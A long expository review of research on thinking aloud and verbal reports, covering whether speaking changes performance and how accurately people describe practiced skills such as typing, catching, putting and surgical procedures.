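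If someone goes quiet during the real task, the experimenter says something like "keep talking". Schooler and colleagues gave a reminder after 15 seconds of silence. With this wording, the experimenter doesn't ask for a reason or suggest what kind of thought to mention, as they would with "Why did you do that?" Even so, Russo and colleagues advise experimenters to give few reminders and more practice beforehand, because pressing for a fuller report risks disturbing the task.

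The silent group works on the same problems without being told to think aloud. In Schooler and colleagues' experiments, the experimenter sat attentively near every participant, whether or not they were speaking. Otherwise, the experimenter's presence might have caused any difference between the groups.

### The average effect

In *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) combined the results of 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. Ericsson was helping to test his own theory. For plain thinking aloud, the correlation between speaking and performance was −.03, which they could not distinguish from zero. If half of all participants solved a problem, a correlation of that size would mean about 48.5% of those thinking aloud and 51.5% of those working in silence solved it. Allowing for other factors, such as whether a task was mainly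 visual, did not change this conclusion.

People who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than people who worked in silence. Hertzum and Holmegaard report that in the 27 studies that asked for explanations, with 875 participants, explaining accounted for an average of 24% of the variation in performance. That would be a correlation of about .49, which is large. They may have misread a correlation of .24 as a percentage, in which case explaining accounted for only about 6% of the variation. Explaining helped in either case, but a researcher planning a study would need to know which figure is right.

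Explaining doesn't help with every task. Hertzum and Holmegaard describe an experiment in which people had to act quickly to fight a simulated forest fire. Those who gave reasons for their actions did worse than those who said nothing. Those who only thought aloud came in between, and did not differ reliably from either group. In the studies that Fox and colleagues combined, people generally took longer over a task when they had to report on it in any way.

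An average effect near zero is good evidence that thinking aloud doesn't generally help or harm people's performance. It is weaker evidence about any single task, because the average can include some tasks that people do better while thinking aloud and others that they do worse.

### Tasks that change when people speak

Russo and colleagues found both kinds of change in one experiment. They had 24 students do mental addition, choose the gamble with the higher expected payoff, solve anagrams, and complete Raven's progressive matrices, a test in which people choose the figure that completes a pattern. Each student did each task under a different condition, such as thinking aloud or working in silence. The table shows average times for the problems they solved correctly.

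| Task | Accuracy when thinking aloud | Time in silence | Time thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three three-digit numbers | 14 percentage points lower | 14.8 seconds | 15.9 seconds |
| Choosing between gambles | 20 percentage points higher | 33.8 seconds | 41.2 seconds |
| Anagrams | No significant change | 14.2 seconds | 20.4 seconds |
| Raven's matrices | No significant change | 35.8 seconds | 38.4 seconds |

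Thinking aloud made no significant difference to accuracy averaged over the four tasks, but that average includes two large changes in opposite directions.

Ericsson and Simon can explain the result for addition. The students had to add the columns from right to left without going back, so they had to hold partial results in mind, and Ericsson and Simon had warned that speaking could disrupt a task that loads short-term memory in this way. The gambles are harder for them to explain. In one, students chose between a 32% chance of winning $6.90 and a 54% chance of winning $4.30. The expected payoffs are about $2.21 and $2.32, so the second gamble is slightly better. Students could think about these numbers in words, so saying them aloud should not have affected their choices.

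Russo and colleagues suggest that the students made more effort when an experimenter could hear their mistakes. Multiplying in one's head is tedious, and people working in silence may take shortcuts. If so, a student who multiplied aloud accurately reported how they chose, but the report would mislead a researcher who wanted to know how people choose when nobody is listening.

On each task, only six students thought aloud and six others worked in silence, so one or two people with a gift for mental arithmetic could account for part of a difference. Russo and colleagues' analysis allowed for some students being more accurate overall, but not for a student being good at sums and bad at anagrams. Ericsson and Simon's theory implied that thinking aloud would be more likely to affect Raven's matrices than the gambles, because people have to put shapes into words, but the results showed the opposite.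 Russo and colleagues conclude that researchers can't yet rely on theory to predict which tasks thinking aloud will affect, and should include a silent group each time. Even with so few students, that advice seems sound.

The silent group also has to be similar in age to the group that thinks aloud, because thinking aloud can affect older and younger adults differently. In *How to Gain Eleven IQ Points in Ten Minutes* (2010), Fox and Charness report that older adults did better on Raven's matrices when they thought aloud, while younger adults did not. The older adults' improvement was 0.73 standard deviations (about 11 IQ points) in the first experiment and 0.92 in a repeat with 30 more older adults, whose average age was 73.

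Despite the title, the participants had not become more intelligent generally. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (Double and Birney, 2019) reports that thinking aloud made no difference when the same people memorized pairs of items, compared cubes or multiplied in their heads. Fox and Charness tested whether speaking helps older people ignore irrelevant information and found no evidence that it does, so the cause of the improvement is still unclear. A researcher who had tested Raven's matrices only with students, as Russo and colleagues did, would have wrongly assumed that thinking aloud does not affect anyone's performance.

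Adding even a small question to the procedure can also affect performance. Double and Birney found that asking people to rate their confidence after each Raven's problem raised the scores of those who were confident in their reasoning and lowered the scores of those who weren't. Rating their confidence requires people to judge their performance, which plain thinking aloud does not.

Most of this research concerns people doing one task without interruption. Hertzum and Holmegaard had 32 people break four-digit codes while repeatedly interrupting them with small matching tasks. People who were thinking aloud took longer to respond to the interruptions. The effect of thinking aloud on how often they broke the code depended on whether a sound, a signal on the screen or both announced the interruption. Time pressure did not alter the effects of thinking aloud. The results suggest that when someone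 is interrupted during a task, the effects of thinking aloud may need to be checked separately, even if it was harmless when the same person did the task undisturbed.

### Problems solved by insight

Schooler and colleagues argue that thinking aloud interferes with solving insight problems, in which people typically reach a dead end and then suddenly see the answer. In one such problem, a man dies in a car accident and his injured son is taken to hospital, where the doctor looks at the boy and says, "This child is my son!" People may be stuck until it occurs to them that the doctor is the boy's mother. Schooler and colleagues propose that this idea grows more active in memory before people are aware of it, and that talking keeps their attention on thoughts they can already put into words.

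In one study, 40 students tried three insight problems and three that people can solve step by step. Students who thought aloud solved fewer of the insight problems than those who worked in silence, but did as well on the others. In a second experiment, with 80 students, thinking aloud lowered the success rate of students who got no hint by 35 percentage points on insight problems and by less than two on the others. This counts against the idea that talking simply uses up attention, because the step-by-step problems were at least as difficult, so success on them should have fallen as well.

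Other students in the second experiment got a hint that some problems might require a new approach. Those who thought aloud did worse than those who worked silently on both kinds of problem, by 22 points on insight problems and 29 on ordinary ones. Without the hint, thinking aloud had not hurt performance on ordinary problems. Schooler and colleagues suggest that the hint led people to treat these problems as if they needed insight.

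The 35-point difference is probably larger than the effect on insight problems in general. Schooler and colleagues chose these three problems because, in two earlier experiments, people had done especially badly on them after putting their thoughts into words.

Later researchers disagree about whether the effect exists. Fleck and Weisberg found that people who thought aloud solved as many insight problems as people who worked in silence. Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty (2010), in *Verbalization and problem solving*, compared 40 people thinking aloud with 40 working in silence on verbal and spatial problems, some of which required insight. Thinking aloud did more harm on spatial problems than on verbal ones, but its effect did not differ significantly between insight and non-insight problems. The harm on spatial problems doesn't fit Ericsson and Simon's theory well either, since under that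 theory putting a mental picture into words should only slow people down.

Macchi, Poli and Caravona (2025), in *Dissociable Effects of Verbalization on Solving Insight and Non-Insight Problems*, report much larger effects. They gave 120 students one problem each. Half had to move one of the five lines in a drawing of a deer so that the deer looked in another direction. Of those who worked in silence, 57% solved it, compared with 13% of those who had to speak. The other half had to replace letters with numbers to make a sum correct. On this problem, 30% of those who worked in silence succeeded, compared with 80% of those who had to speak.

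Macchi and colleagues used only one problem of each kind, so it is hard to tell which difference between the problems mattered. The deer problem requires insight, but it is also spatial, so Gilhooly and colleagues' distinction could explain the harm just as well. Macchi and colleagues also had the speakers explain their procedure, which goes beyond plain thinking aloud. The 50-point improvement on the sum is therefore weak evidence about thinking aloud alone, though it fits Fox and colleagues' finding that explaining tends to help.

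A record of someone solving an insight problem aloud may be missing the most important step, even if speaking did no harm. Schooler and colleagues cite the psychologist Durkin, who observed in 1937 that people usually fell silent just before they saw the solution. An experimenter who reminds them to keep talking may therefore interrupt them just as they are about to see it.

### Judgments that change when people give reasons

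Having to give reasons can change a person's preferences as well as their success at solving problems. Schooler and colleagues describe a 1991 experiment by Wilson and Schooler in which people tasted and rated several brands of strawberry jam. Some of them wrote down the reasons for their preferences first. The ratings of people who hadn't given reasons agreed quite well with those of taste experts from the magazine *Consumer Reports*, while the ratings of people who had given reasons agreed little.

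This suggests that the people who gave reasons judged the jams differently, though not necessarily badly, since people may reasonably disagree with experts about jam. Wilson and Schooler think that people who gave reasons relied on the features of the taste they could put into words and ignored the rest.

The reasons people wrote down also agreed closely with the ratings they went on to give, so the tasters may have known why they gave those ratings. Someone who wrote that a jam was too sweet may then have marked it down for being sweet. But the same taster might have liked the jam if nobody had asked for reasons. In that case, the explanation is true only of a judgment that the question helped to produce.

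This result is a reason not to ask people for explanations when studying how they judge without them. It doesn't count against plain thinking aloud, because the participants wrote their explanations after tasting.

### Why unchanged performance does not make a report true

Suppose two groups of adults do simple sums, one thinking aloud and the other in silence, and both get the same number right. When people in the first group see 9 + 7, they remember that the answer is 16. They then say "ten and six, sixteen" because they think the experimenter wants to hear some working. Speaking has not affected their answers, but their account of how they reached them is false. Comparing the two groups' scores could not reveal this, because the scores measure only how many sums people got right.

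Comparing people who think aloud with a silent group cannot show whether the spoken reports are complete, because a person might leave out half of their thoughts and still do as well as everyone else. The Carnegie Foundation's *The Think-Aloud Protocol* (2007) repeats an analogy between listening to someone think aloud and watching a dolphin at sea. The observer sees the dolphin only when it surfaces and has to infer the rest of its route.

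People who think aloud are often silent. MeasuringU's *10 Key Takeaways from the Latest Research on Thinking Aloud* reports that in 27 recordings of usability tests, people spoke for only about a third of their time on a task. They may have been reading or waiting for some of the rest, so they didn't necessarily leave out two thirds of their thoughts. Incomplete reports can still be useful. MeasuringU also reports that evaluators found 36 to 50% more problems when watching people think aloud than when watching people work in silence.

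### Checking reports against other evidence

To check whether a report is true, researchers need other evidence of what the person did. Besides a computer log of what the person looked up, they can use how long the person took, where the person looked, or a program that follows the steps the person described.

Comparing one report with another is a weaker check, but it can still reveal problems. Russo and colleagues also had students solve problems in silence and say immediately afterwards what they had been thinking. On all four tasks, students who could see only their answer while reporting made fewer statements than students who thought aloud, from 25% fewer for addition to 74% fewer for Raven's matrices. On the addition problems, they mentioned 82% fewer early steps but only 30% fewer later ones. This looks like forgetting, since seeing an answer such as 1,482 does little to help anyone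 recall the partial sums that led to it.

Students who saw the addition problem again when they reported their steps made an average of 13.3 statements, compared with 10.1 from those who thought aloud. Russo and colleagues suspect that the students who saw the problem again invented some steps by reconstructing the solution. The extra statements fit that suspicion, because anyone who sees three numbers again can easily add them a second time and describe that. But students who thought aloud were busy holding partial results in mind, and may have left out steps that the others reported truthfully. The researchers had no separate record of how the students added, so they could not tell how many of the reported steps were invented.

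Response times can provide part of such a record. Working out an answer usually takes longer than remembering it, and longer still when there are more steps. So if someone says they calculated one answer and remembered another, a researcher can check whether the calculated one took longer. This check can't show that every step in the report is right, since two different methods can take equally long.

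Response times are especially useful when the experimenter may have influenced what people say. In 2001, Kirk and Ashcraft reported that their instructions biased how adults said they had solved simple arithmetic problems. People might say "I counted" more often because the experimenter has made counting sound normal, or because the instructions have led them to count. People who really are counting should take longer on problems that require more counting, while those who only say they counted should have response times like those of people who remember the answer. Under either explanation, the proportion of people who say they count is not a sound measure of how adults ordinarily do arithmetic.

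Eye movements can show whether a person looked at the information they say they used. Someone who claims to have compared the payoffs of two gambles before looking at the odds should have looked at the payoffs first. But looking at something doesn't prove that it affected the decision, since the doctors checked facts they didn't use. Eye movements are therefore better for catching a false claim about what someone looked at than for confirming a claim about why they made a choice. Russo and colleagues also think eye movements reveal less detail than speech.

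Researchers can also write a program that follows the steps a person reported, and test it on problems they didn't use to write it. This works well for puzzles with visible moves, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which people move disks from peg to peg and a researcher can compare each move with the program's. If the person and the program make the same moves and the same mistakes, the report was probably accurate about at least part of the person's method. But the match is weaker evidence if a program that used a different method would have made the same moves.

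### When a concurrent report is good evidence

Plain thinking aloud works best as evidence of what a person has in mind during a task that takes several seconds and produces results they can put into words along the way. If someone working out 17 × 6 for the first time says "sixty" and later "forty-two", they were probably thinking of those numbers. The evidence is stronger if similar people do just as well in silence, and if the person takes longer over problems that need more of the steps they describe. It does not support any reasons they give for working that way.

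Researchers should be more careful with spatial problems, tasks that require people to hold a lot in mind, and tasks that require quick responses to interruptions. Speaking may change how people do these, so even a true report may not describe how they work in silence. Experiments on insight problems conflict, so researchers would need to test the particular problems they want to use. If speaking does lower success, a recording may still show what people tried before they got stuck, but it is poor evidence of how they would have found the answer without speaking.

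In a highly practiced task such as typing, a person asked to think aloud may say almost nothing and perform as well as in silence. A researcher could conclude that speaking did no harm, but would have learned almost nothing about how the typist finds the keys.

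## Laboratory tests of typing, catching, putting and other practiced skills

A typist who falls silent while thinking aloud may be able to find the keys with their fingers but not say where they are. They may have memorized the layout as a beginner and then lost the ability to state it, as knowledge compilation would lead us to expect. Or they may have hunted for keys until their fingers went to the right places, without ever being able to state the layout. An experimenter who tests only skilled typists can't distinguish these cases, because the typist falls silent in both. Poor reports from skilled people therefore don't show that practice removes access, since those people may never have had it.

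Some skilled people can't say what guides their performance, and others confidently give a wrong account of it. In some tasks, describing a skill, or just attending to its details, makes people worse at it.

### Where the keys are

Snyder, Ashitaka and colleagues (2013), in *What skilled typists don’t know about the QWERTY keyboard*, gave 100 people a short typing test and then asked them to fill in a picture of a blank keyboard. They typed 72 words a minute with 94% accuracy, but on average placed only about 15 of the 26 letters correctly (57%). Other typists, asked for one particular key at a time, were 79% accurate. The easier question thus closed more than half of the gap between what people could type and what they could state, which supports Newell and Shanks's demand for sensitive tests. The rest of the gap reflects both missing and false knowledge, since typists also put letters in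 the wrong places.

Liu, Crump and Logan (2010), in *Do you know where your fingers have been?*, asked typists in which direction one letter lay from another. Those who had to imagine the keyboard made larger errors and took longer than those who could look at it, and they also did worse than those who typed the two letters before answering. Typists evidently learned something from typing the letters that they couldn't otherwise state, but they didn't need introspective access to learn it, just as someone can relearn a phone number by watching themselves dial it.

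Gordon Logan, who proposed instance theory, and Matthew Crump studied what typists know about their hands. In an experiment published in 2009, they told typists to type only the letters that belong to one hand. This slowed the typists down and caused errors, even when every letter belonged to that hand. Typists had no such trouble when colors marked the same letters. Logan and Crump explain that one process chooses the words and another turns them into keystrokes, and that the first has no record of which hand types which letter. To find out, typists have to slow down and watch their own output. The typists didn't have to describe anything, so the harm came from monitoring their hands.

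In 2010, Logan and Crump reported an experiment in which a computer secretly corrected some of the typists' errors on the screen and inserted errors into words they had typed correctly. Typists tended to take credit for the corrections and blame for the inserted errors, yet their typing slowed only after errors they had really made. Their reports were false in much the same way as those in choice blindness, but concerned a highly practiced skill. However, the typists had little reason to distrust the screen, which is normally a good guide to what one has typed.

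These results don't show whether typists once knew more about the layout. Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to ‘let your fingers do the walking’* (2013) describes a further test by Snyder and colleagues, in which 24 skilled typists learned the Dvorak keyboard, which has most letters in different places. Once they were reasonably proficient, they could place 17 letters on average, about as many as typists could on the ordinary keyboard. Logan concluded that people don't consciously learn the layout in the first place.

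That claim goes further than the result supports. A test given after training can't show what people knew in their first hour, and 17 letters is far more than anyone would get by guessing. These typists had learned a good part of the layout in a form they could state. Logan told Vanderbilt University that one of the first assignments in his boyhood typing class was to memorize the keyboard. Typists who learned that way could once state the layout. If they now do no better than self-taught typists of the same speed, that would be evidence that they had lost that knowledge.

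### Where the ball is going

Catching is a clearer example of a skill people learn without words. Adults tell children to keep their eye on the ball, and the children learn the rest by trying. In *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010) compared what people say about catching with the rule they seem to follow, which concerns the angle at which they look up at the ball.

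Suppose someone throws a ball straight at a catcher's eyes from the same height, and ignore air resistance. If the whole flight takes *T* seconds and the ball's horizontal speed is *v*, then after *t* seconds its height above eye level is (*g*/2) × *t* × (*T* − *t*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Its remaining distance from the catcher is *v* × (*T* − *t*). The tangent of the gaze angle, *α*, is the height divided by the distance, so *T* − *t* cancels:

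tan *α* = *gt* / 2*v*

The tangent grows at a constant rate, so the angle rises more and more slowly but never falls. For a ball thrown from 8 meters away at 45 degrees, the catcher looks up at about 27 degrees when the ball is at its highest, and at almost 45 degrees just before it arrives. The catcher's gaze keeps rising through the second half of the flight, while the ball is falling.

The ball will land in front of the catcher if the angle starts to fall, and will go overhead if the angle rises faster and faster. A person can therefore reach the ball without working out in advance where it will land, by running so that the angle keeps rising but more and more slowly. Reed and colleagues report that this account explains 99% of the variation in earlier data on how people run to catch balls thrown directly toward them.

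They first asked 18 people, who all considered themselves above average at ball games, how they would know whether to move forward or back. Only one mentioned the angle of gaze. He was a physics graduate student who tried to work out the answer on the spot, got the rule wrong, and said he had never thought of it before. Some of the others credited experience but couldn't say what it had taught them. The rest said they were in the right place if the highest point of the ball's flight was halfway between them and the thrower.

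The players can't have been using the ball's highest point to decide where to run. Fielders start running in the right direction before the ball reaches that point, and they can't identify it from where they stand. Someone watching from the side could see it easily. The players seem to have explained their own catching from a spectator's position, as Nisbett and Wilson's theory predicts.

Perhaps they knew about the angle but didn't think to mention it, so Reed and colleagues explained it to 24 students and asked how it would change during five kinds of throw. Accuracy ranged from 98% for the easiest throw to 28% for a ball caught at eye level, where most students said their gaze would go up and then down. They were just as confident about this throw as about the others. Reed and colleagues suggest that even the correct answers came from the wrong theory that the gaze goes wherever the ball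 goes. This theory gives the right answer for a ball that lands short, so a correct answer there isn't evidence of introspective access.

The judges who scored these descriptions reportedly agreed little, at .21 on a scale from 0 to 1. A third experiment avoided the problem by having people choose from seven fixed descriptions. Nine students caught balls while concentrating on their angle of gaze, and chose a description immediately after each throw. A video camera recorded the actual angles. The table shows which descriptions the students chose after the catch closest to eye level, when everyone's gaze had risen throughout at a slowing rate.

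| Description chosen | Students |
|---|---|
| Up at a decreasing rate (correct) | 1 |
| Up, then constant | 6 |
| Up, then sharply down at the last moment | 2 |

Six of the eight wrong answers are nearly right, because an angle that rises more and more slowly may feel as though it has stopped rising. Reed and colleagues reply that people can use changes in much steeper angles to control their running, so they must detect changes like these. But people may detect a change well enough to guide their running without noticing it. Only two students clearly described something that hadn't happened. Ericsson and Simon's model doesn't predict an accurate report here, because the flights lasted only about a second, which is close to the shortest step they expect short-term memory to represent.

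The skilled players' confidence is harder to explain away. In this experiment, they rated their confidence at 7.7 out of 10 on average, compared with 5.4 for people who didn't play ball games, but they were no more accurate. There were only two skilled players, so the difference in confidence may not hold for others. Skill and accuracy were also unrelated among the 24 students, seven of whom played for their university or region.

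The psychologists Shanks and St. John have argued that some knowledge may be stored only as the strengths of connections in a network, which would leave people nothing to report. Their failure to report it would then not show unconscious knowledge in the usual sense. Reed and colleagues accept this description of the rule, and cite a simulated network that came to follow it after about 50 generations of selection. But they insist that the angle of gaze is different, because people can generally tell whether they are looking up or down. People therefore got wrong something they could in principle have noticed, in addition to being unable to put the rule into words.

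### Golf in general and one putt in particular

Golfers usually have lessons, so they can say more about their skill than people can about catching. In 2001, the psychologists Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr asked novice and expert golfers for a general account of how to putt and, separately, for a description of the putt they had just made. The experts gave fuller general accounts but remembered less about the particular putt. Novices reported about two more steps than experts in the mechanics of the stroke, such as the position of the hands.

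The distinction matters because a golfer, like the driver asked about braking in general, can give a general account without remembering any single stroke, but can describe the last putt accurately only if they attended to it at the time. If Beilock and Carr had asked only for the general account, they would have concluded that experts have better access to their skill than novices. Asking only about the last putt might have led them to think that experts had forgotten how putting works.

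In *Cognitive Mediation of Putting*, Arsal, Eccles and Ericsson object to how Beilock and Carr asked golfers about their last putt. The golfers had to describe the putt in enough detail for a friend to repeat it, which calls for an explanation rather than a memory of their thoughts. They also answered some time after the putt, when they had already made at least 70 putts. One expert's answer listed looking at the target, taking the putter back and swinging through the ball, all of which an observer could have seen.

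These are good reasons to doubt that the answers describe what the golfers were thinking. They explain the difference between experts and novices less well. Experts have more general knowledge of putting, so if they had used it to fill in their accounts of the last putt, they could have listed more steps than the novices, but they listed fewer. They may, however, have left out what they expected any golfing friend to know.

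In *Expertise, attention, and memory in sensorimotor skill execution*, Beilock, Wierenga and Carr (2002) tested the role of attention by having golfers listen for words while putting. Experienced golfers putted as well as they did without the listening task. They later recognized more of the words than novices did, but remembered less about particular putts. With an oddly shaped and weighted putter, they remembered much more about each putt, but listening for words made their putting worse. After years of practice, they could evidently still remember their strokes, but had less need to attend to them when using an ordinary putter.

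Arsal and colleagues, including Ericsson of the think-aloud theory, had 52 golfers think aloud while putting. The more skilled half voiced 5.97 relevant thoughts per putt, and the less skilled half 4.08. But the skilled golfers also took about four seconds longer, which gave them more time to talk. A rough correction for time reduces their lead from 46% to about 20%. The experimenter also knew which golfers were skilled, although everyone received the same instructions. Thinking aloud slowed both groups but didn't change how many putts they holed.

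Much of the difference was in thoughts about strategy, such as judging the distance or choosing a line. The skilled golfers voiced about one and a half such thoughts per putt, roughly twice as many as the others, and they said more when they putted from a new place. Neither group said much about the mechanics of the stroke. This result conflicts with the idea that skilled people stop thinking, but does little to challenge the idea that they stop attending to their movements. A golfer can truthfully report planning a putt and still have almost nothing to say about how their arms carried out the plan.

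The number of thoughts an expert reports also depends on the procedure. Arsal and colleagues describe a study by Toner and Moran in which 18 expert golfers made the same putt ten times and then voiced their thoughts. They reported only 39 in total, about two each. In Arsal and colleagues' experiment, skilled golfers already had fewer thoughts on the second of two identical putts. Having people repeat one putt many times in a laboratory may therefore make the skill look more automatic than it is on a golf course.

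### Describing a putt before taking another

Flegal and Anderson (2008), in *Overthinking skilled motor performance*, tested whether describing a putting stroke afterward could harm the next one. Eighty golfers putted from 183 centimeters until they had made three successful putts in a row. Half then spent five minutes writing down every detail they could remember of their putting, while the others did an unrelated verbal task. All the golfers then tried to make three in a row again.

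Among the better golfers, those who had described their putting needed twice as many attempts as those who hadn't, which put them level with the weaker golfers. Describing had no measurable effect on the weaker golfers. The amount and type of detail people wrote made no apparent difference. Flegal and Anderson suggest that recalling facts about a skill may temporarily suppress the memory system that runs it, or that people may keep attending to what they have just described.

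The better golfers were not experts. They had played for almost nine years and averaged 42.5 strokes over nine holes. Michael Anderson (not the Anderson who proposed knowledge compilation) said in the University of St Andrews' *Putting off the perfect putt?* that professionals might be less vulnerable if they had practiced talking about their skill. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

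No direct replication seems to have appeared. In the closest follow-up, *Novice motor performance* (2012), Chauvel, Maquestiaux and colleagues trained 80 beginners to putt. Half practiced close to the hole, where they seldom missed, and half practiced farther away, where they missed about half the time. People who miss a lot tend to try out ideas about what they are doing wrong, so the second group should have learned more that they could put into words. Half of each group then spent three minutes describing their putting.

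When everyone moved to a new distance, describing their putting made no reliable difference to people who had seldom missed. Among those who had missed often, people who hadn't described their putting improved from 24.8 successful putts out of 40 to 30.5, while those who had described it improved from 26.3 to 28.8. On Flegal and Anderson's account, the harm should have been greatest for people who relied least on verbal knowledge, but it appeared in the group that had missed often, which relied on it more. Part of the apparent harm comes from the describers' higher score before they described anything, and the final scores differ by fewer than two putts.

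With only 20 golfers in each of Flegal and Anderson's groups, a few long runs of misses could have changed the results considerably. Other findings about golf putting have failed to replicate. *Expecting to teach a novel golf putting task did not enhance retention* reports one failure, and FORRT's *Enhanced expectancies facilitate golf putting* lists another. Those studies tested different effects, so they don't refute Flegal and Anderson. But a doubling after five minutes of writing is a large effect, and the evidence for it is still limited.

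### Controlling a factory without being able to explain it

Skills that people learn from scratch in the laboratory allow an experimenter to ask about them at different stages. Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent did this in 1984 with a simulated sugar factory. On each turn, people chose the size of the workforce and tried to keep output at a target. The computer calculated the new output from a formula they never saw:

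*P* = 2*W* − *P*₀ + *r*

*W* is the workforce in hundreds, *P*₀ is the previous output in thousands of tons, and *r* is a random number that is −1, 0 or 1. With a workforce of 700 and a previous output of 6,000 tons, the new output will be about 14 − 6 = 8 thousand tons. The same workforce would produce about 10,000 tons if the previous output had been 4,000, which makes the rule hard to guess.

Practice improved people's control of the factory but not their answers to written questions about it. Instruction on how the factory worked improved their answers but not their control. Thinking aloud on its own changed neither, but people who received the instruction and also thought aloud controlled the factory better. The people who had practiced couldn't answer the questions because they lacked the knowledge. They hadn't lost it through practice, since people who had practiced less couldn't answer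 either.

Later researchers asked whether the questions were fair. Buchner, Funke and Berry pointed out in 1995 that someone who controls the factory well keeps it near the target and so meets few different situations. Questions about a factory far from the target cover situations that a good player has hardly seen but a poor player has seen often. A good player could therefore score badly on the questions and still be able to report what they had learned.

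In 1989, Stanley, Mathews and colleagues had people practice controlling the factory for longer and occasionally explain how another person should do it. Newcomers who received these explanations performed better, so the practiced players had useful knowledge they could report. Practice seems to have eventually increased what the players could explain, but their own performance improved well before their explanations became helpful.

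### A shortcut that children used before they reported it

The same delay can appear in much simpler tasks. Robert Siegler and Elsbeth Stern (1998) gave German second-graders problems such as 18 + 24 − 24. A child can add and then subtract, or notice that the two equal numbers cancel and answer 18. Siegler and Stern timed each answer and then asked the child how they had solved the problem. Calculating usually took much longer than four seconds, so an answer within four seconds suggested the child had used the shortcut.

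Nearly 90% of the children gave such fast answers before they first reported the shortcut. On those trials, they typically said that they had added and subtracted. If the times are a good guide, they were misreporting what they had done a few seconds earlier. Most of the children soon began to report the shortcut.

Some children may have known about the shortcut but said they had calculated because that is what teachers expect. Solution times can't rule this out, but it is hard to see why so many would hide the shortcut and then mention it just a few problems later. Either way, these children became better at reporting their method as they practiced. A researcher who stopped after the first fast answers would have found a practiced skill with a wrong explanation, and could easily have concluded that the children had once been able to explain it and no longer could.

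### Which studies can separate lost access from access never had

To show that practice removed access, researchers need evidence that people could once report the knowledge, still use it, and can no longer report it. People who switch from calculating an answer to remembering it don't meet the second condition, because they no longer use the calculation. The table sorts the main experiments by what is known about people's earlier ability to report the knowledge.

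| Task | Evidence about earlier reports | Most likely history |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary keyboard | None for the people tested | Mixed, since some typists memorize the layout and others don't |
| Dvorak keyboard | Tested after training | Partial knowledge from early on, though some may have faded |
| Catching | None, but nobody teaches the rule | Access never had |
| One particular putt | Novices compared with experts | Less attention to the stroke, with memory recoverable |
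| Sugar factory | People compared after different amounts of practice | No access at first, with some gained later |
| Canceling equal numbers | Same children asked after every problem | Access gained after a delay |

Only the putting experiments seem to show much loss of introspective access with practice, but they compare different people, and those who become experts may have attended less to their hands from the beginning. "Loss" is also too strong a word, since experienced golfers recovered detailed memories as soon as an odd putter made them attend to the stroke. On this evidence, memory of a particular performance fades with practice, but the experts had better general knowledge of putting than the novices.

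A stronger test would train two groups to the same level of skill, one with a rule they can state and one without. Researchers know how to produce skill with little verbal knowledge. Reed and colleagues cite work by Masters in which people learned to putt while doing a second task and could afterward report few rules. *Limiting motor skill knowledge via incidental training protects against choking under pressure* describes another such method. Throughout the study, the experimenter would ask both groups the same questions about the rule and the attempt they had just made. If people who had learned the rule became unable to state it while still following it, practice would have removed their access to it. If they could still state it but no longer remembered applying it on the last attempt, they would resemble Beilock and Carr's golfers.

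## Interviews and think-aloud studies with professional experts

Hospitals that need new surgeons have to ask their current surgeons how they work, because they can't follow beginners for years to see how their knowledge changes. Surgeons teach residents, who are qualified doctors training in a specialty, largely by talking them through operations. The builders of expert systems, which are computer programs that apply rules collected from specialists, also rely on specialists' descriptions of their work. These descriptions tend to leave a lot out. A resident who does exactly what a surgeon described may not know what to do when the instrument won't advance, because the surgeon never mentioned that problem.

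Richard Clark, who studies education at the University of Southern California, has worked with David Feldon, Maura Sullivan and others to measure how much experts omit. They attribute the omissions to compiled skill. K. Anders Ericsson, who with Simon developed the theory of thinking aloud, held that experts can report a great deal if researchers give them a task that makes them think.

### What surgeons leave out

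For *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (2008), Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues filmed three surgeons, whom their department considered outstanding teachers, teaching a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. The researchers told them to "think out loud" and describe the steps and decisions as thoroughly as possible, then compared what the surgeons said with a list of 26 steps and a list of decisions.

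| Surgeon | Steps mentioned | Steps explained (how to do them) | Decisions described |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

On average, the surgeons omitted about 65% of the decisions. Sullivan and colleagues give the number of decisions as 14 in some places and 16 in others, but only 16 fits the percentages, because one surgeon described exactly a quarter of the decisions and a quarter of 14 is not a whole number. The three surgeons therefore seem to have described seven, four and six of the 16 decisions.

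A later study from the same university, *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), concerned cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens the airway through the front of the neck. Three surgeons teaching it omitted 71% of the clinical knowledge on the researchers' list, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. They explained how to do only 13% of the actions.

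*An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation*, an article about emergency care for newborns, generalizes from such results and states that medical experts typically fail to describe about 70% of the decisions a procedure requires. The evidence for that number is thin. In 2012, Clark and colleagues reported that trauma surgeons describing from memory how to place a temporary shunt in a damaged artery omitted nearly 70% of the decisions. But the full list of decisions came from an interview with one surgeon, and a second surgeon approved it. The 73% for cricothyrotomy comes from three surgeons and only five decisions, so it represents about 11 omissions out of 15. Across all 46 items on the cricothyrotomy list, the surgeons omitted about 60%.

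A few surgeons at one university left out roughly seventy percent of the listed decisions. That figure depends on what the lists included, and it isn't an estimate of how much experts in general omit.

### Where the full list comes from

Sullivan and colleagues found no established standard in the medical literature for every step and decision in a colonoscopy, so they made their own lists from interviews with the same three surgeons they had filmed. One researcher conducted all the interviews, and nobody checked whether a second would have produced the same lists. The researchers acknowledge that other surgeons might have given different lists.

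Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, describe a more careful way to interview experts about cricothyrotomy. They interviewed six trauma surgeons separately, wrote up each interview and had the surgeon correct it. They then merged the six accounts into a "gold standard" list and sent it to all six for further revision. This protects the list against one surgeon's lapses, but merging the accounts can make a surgeon appear to have left out a step when they didn't.

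Yeung, McMillan and colleagues (2017), in *Developing Cognitive Task Analysis–based Educational Videos for Basic Surgical Skills*, show how much experts' accounts of the same skill can differ. They combined three surgeons' accounts of each of five skills, such as stitching a wound or splinting a hand. Depending on the skill, all three surgeons mentioned only 30 to 48% of the steps on the combined list, and the average surgeon omitted 27 to 40%.

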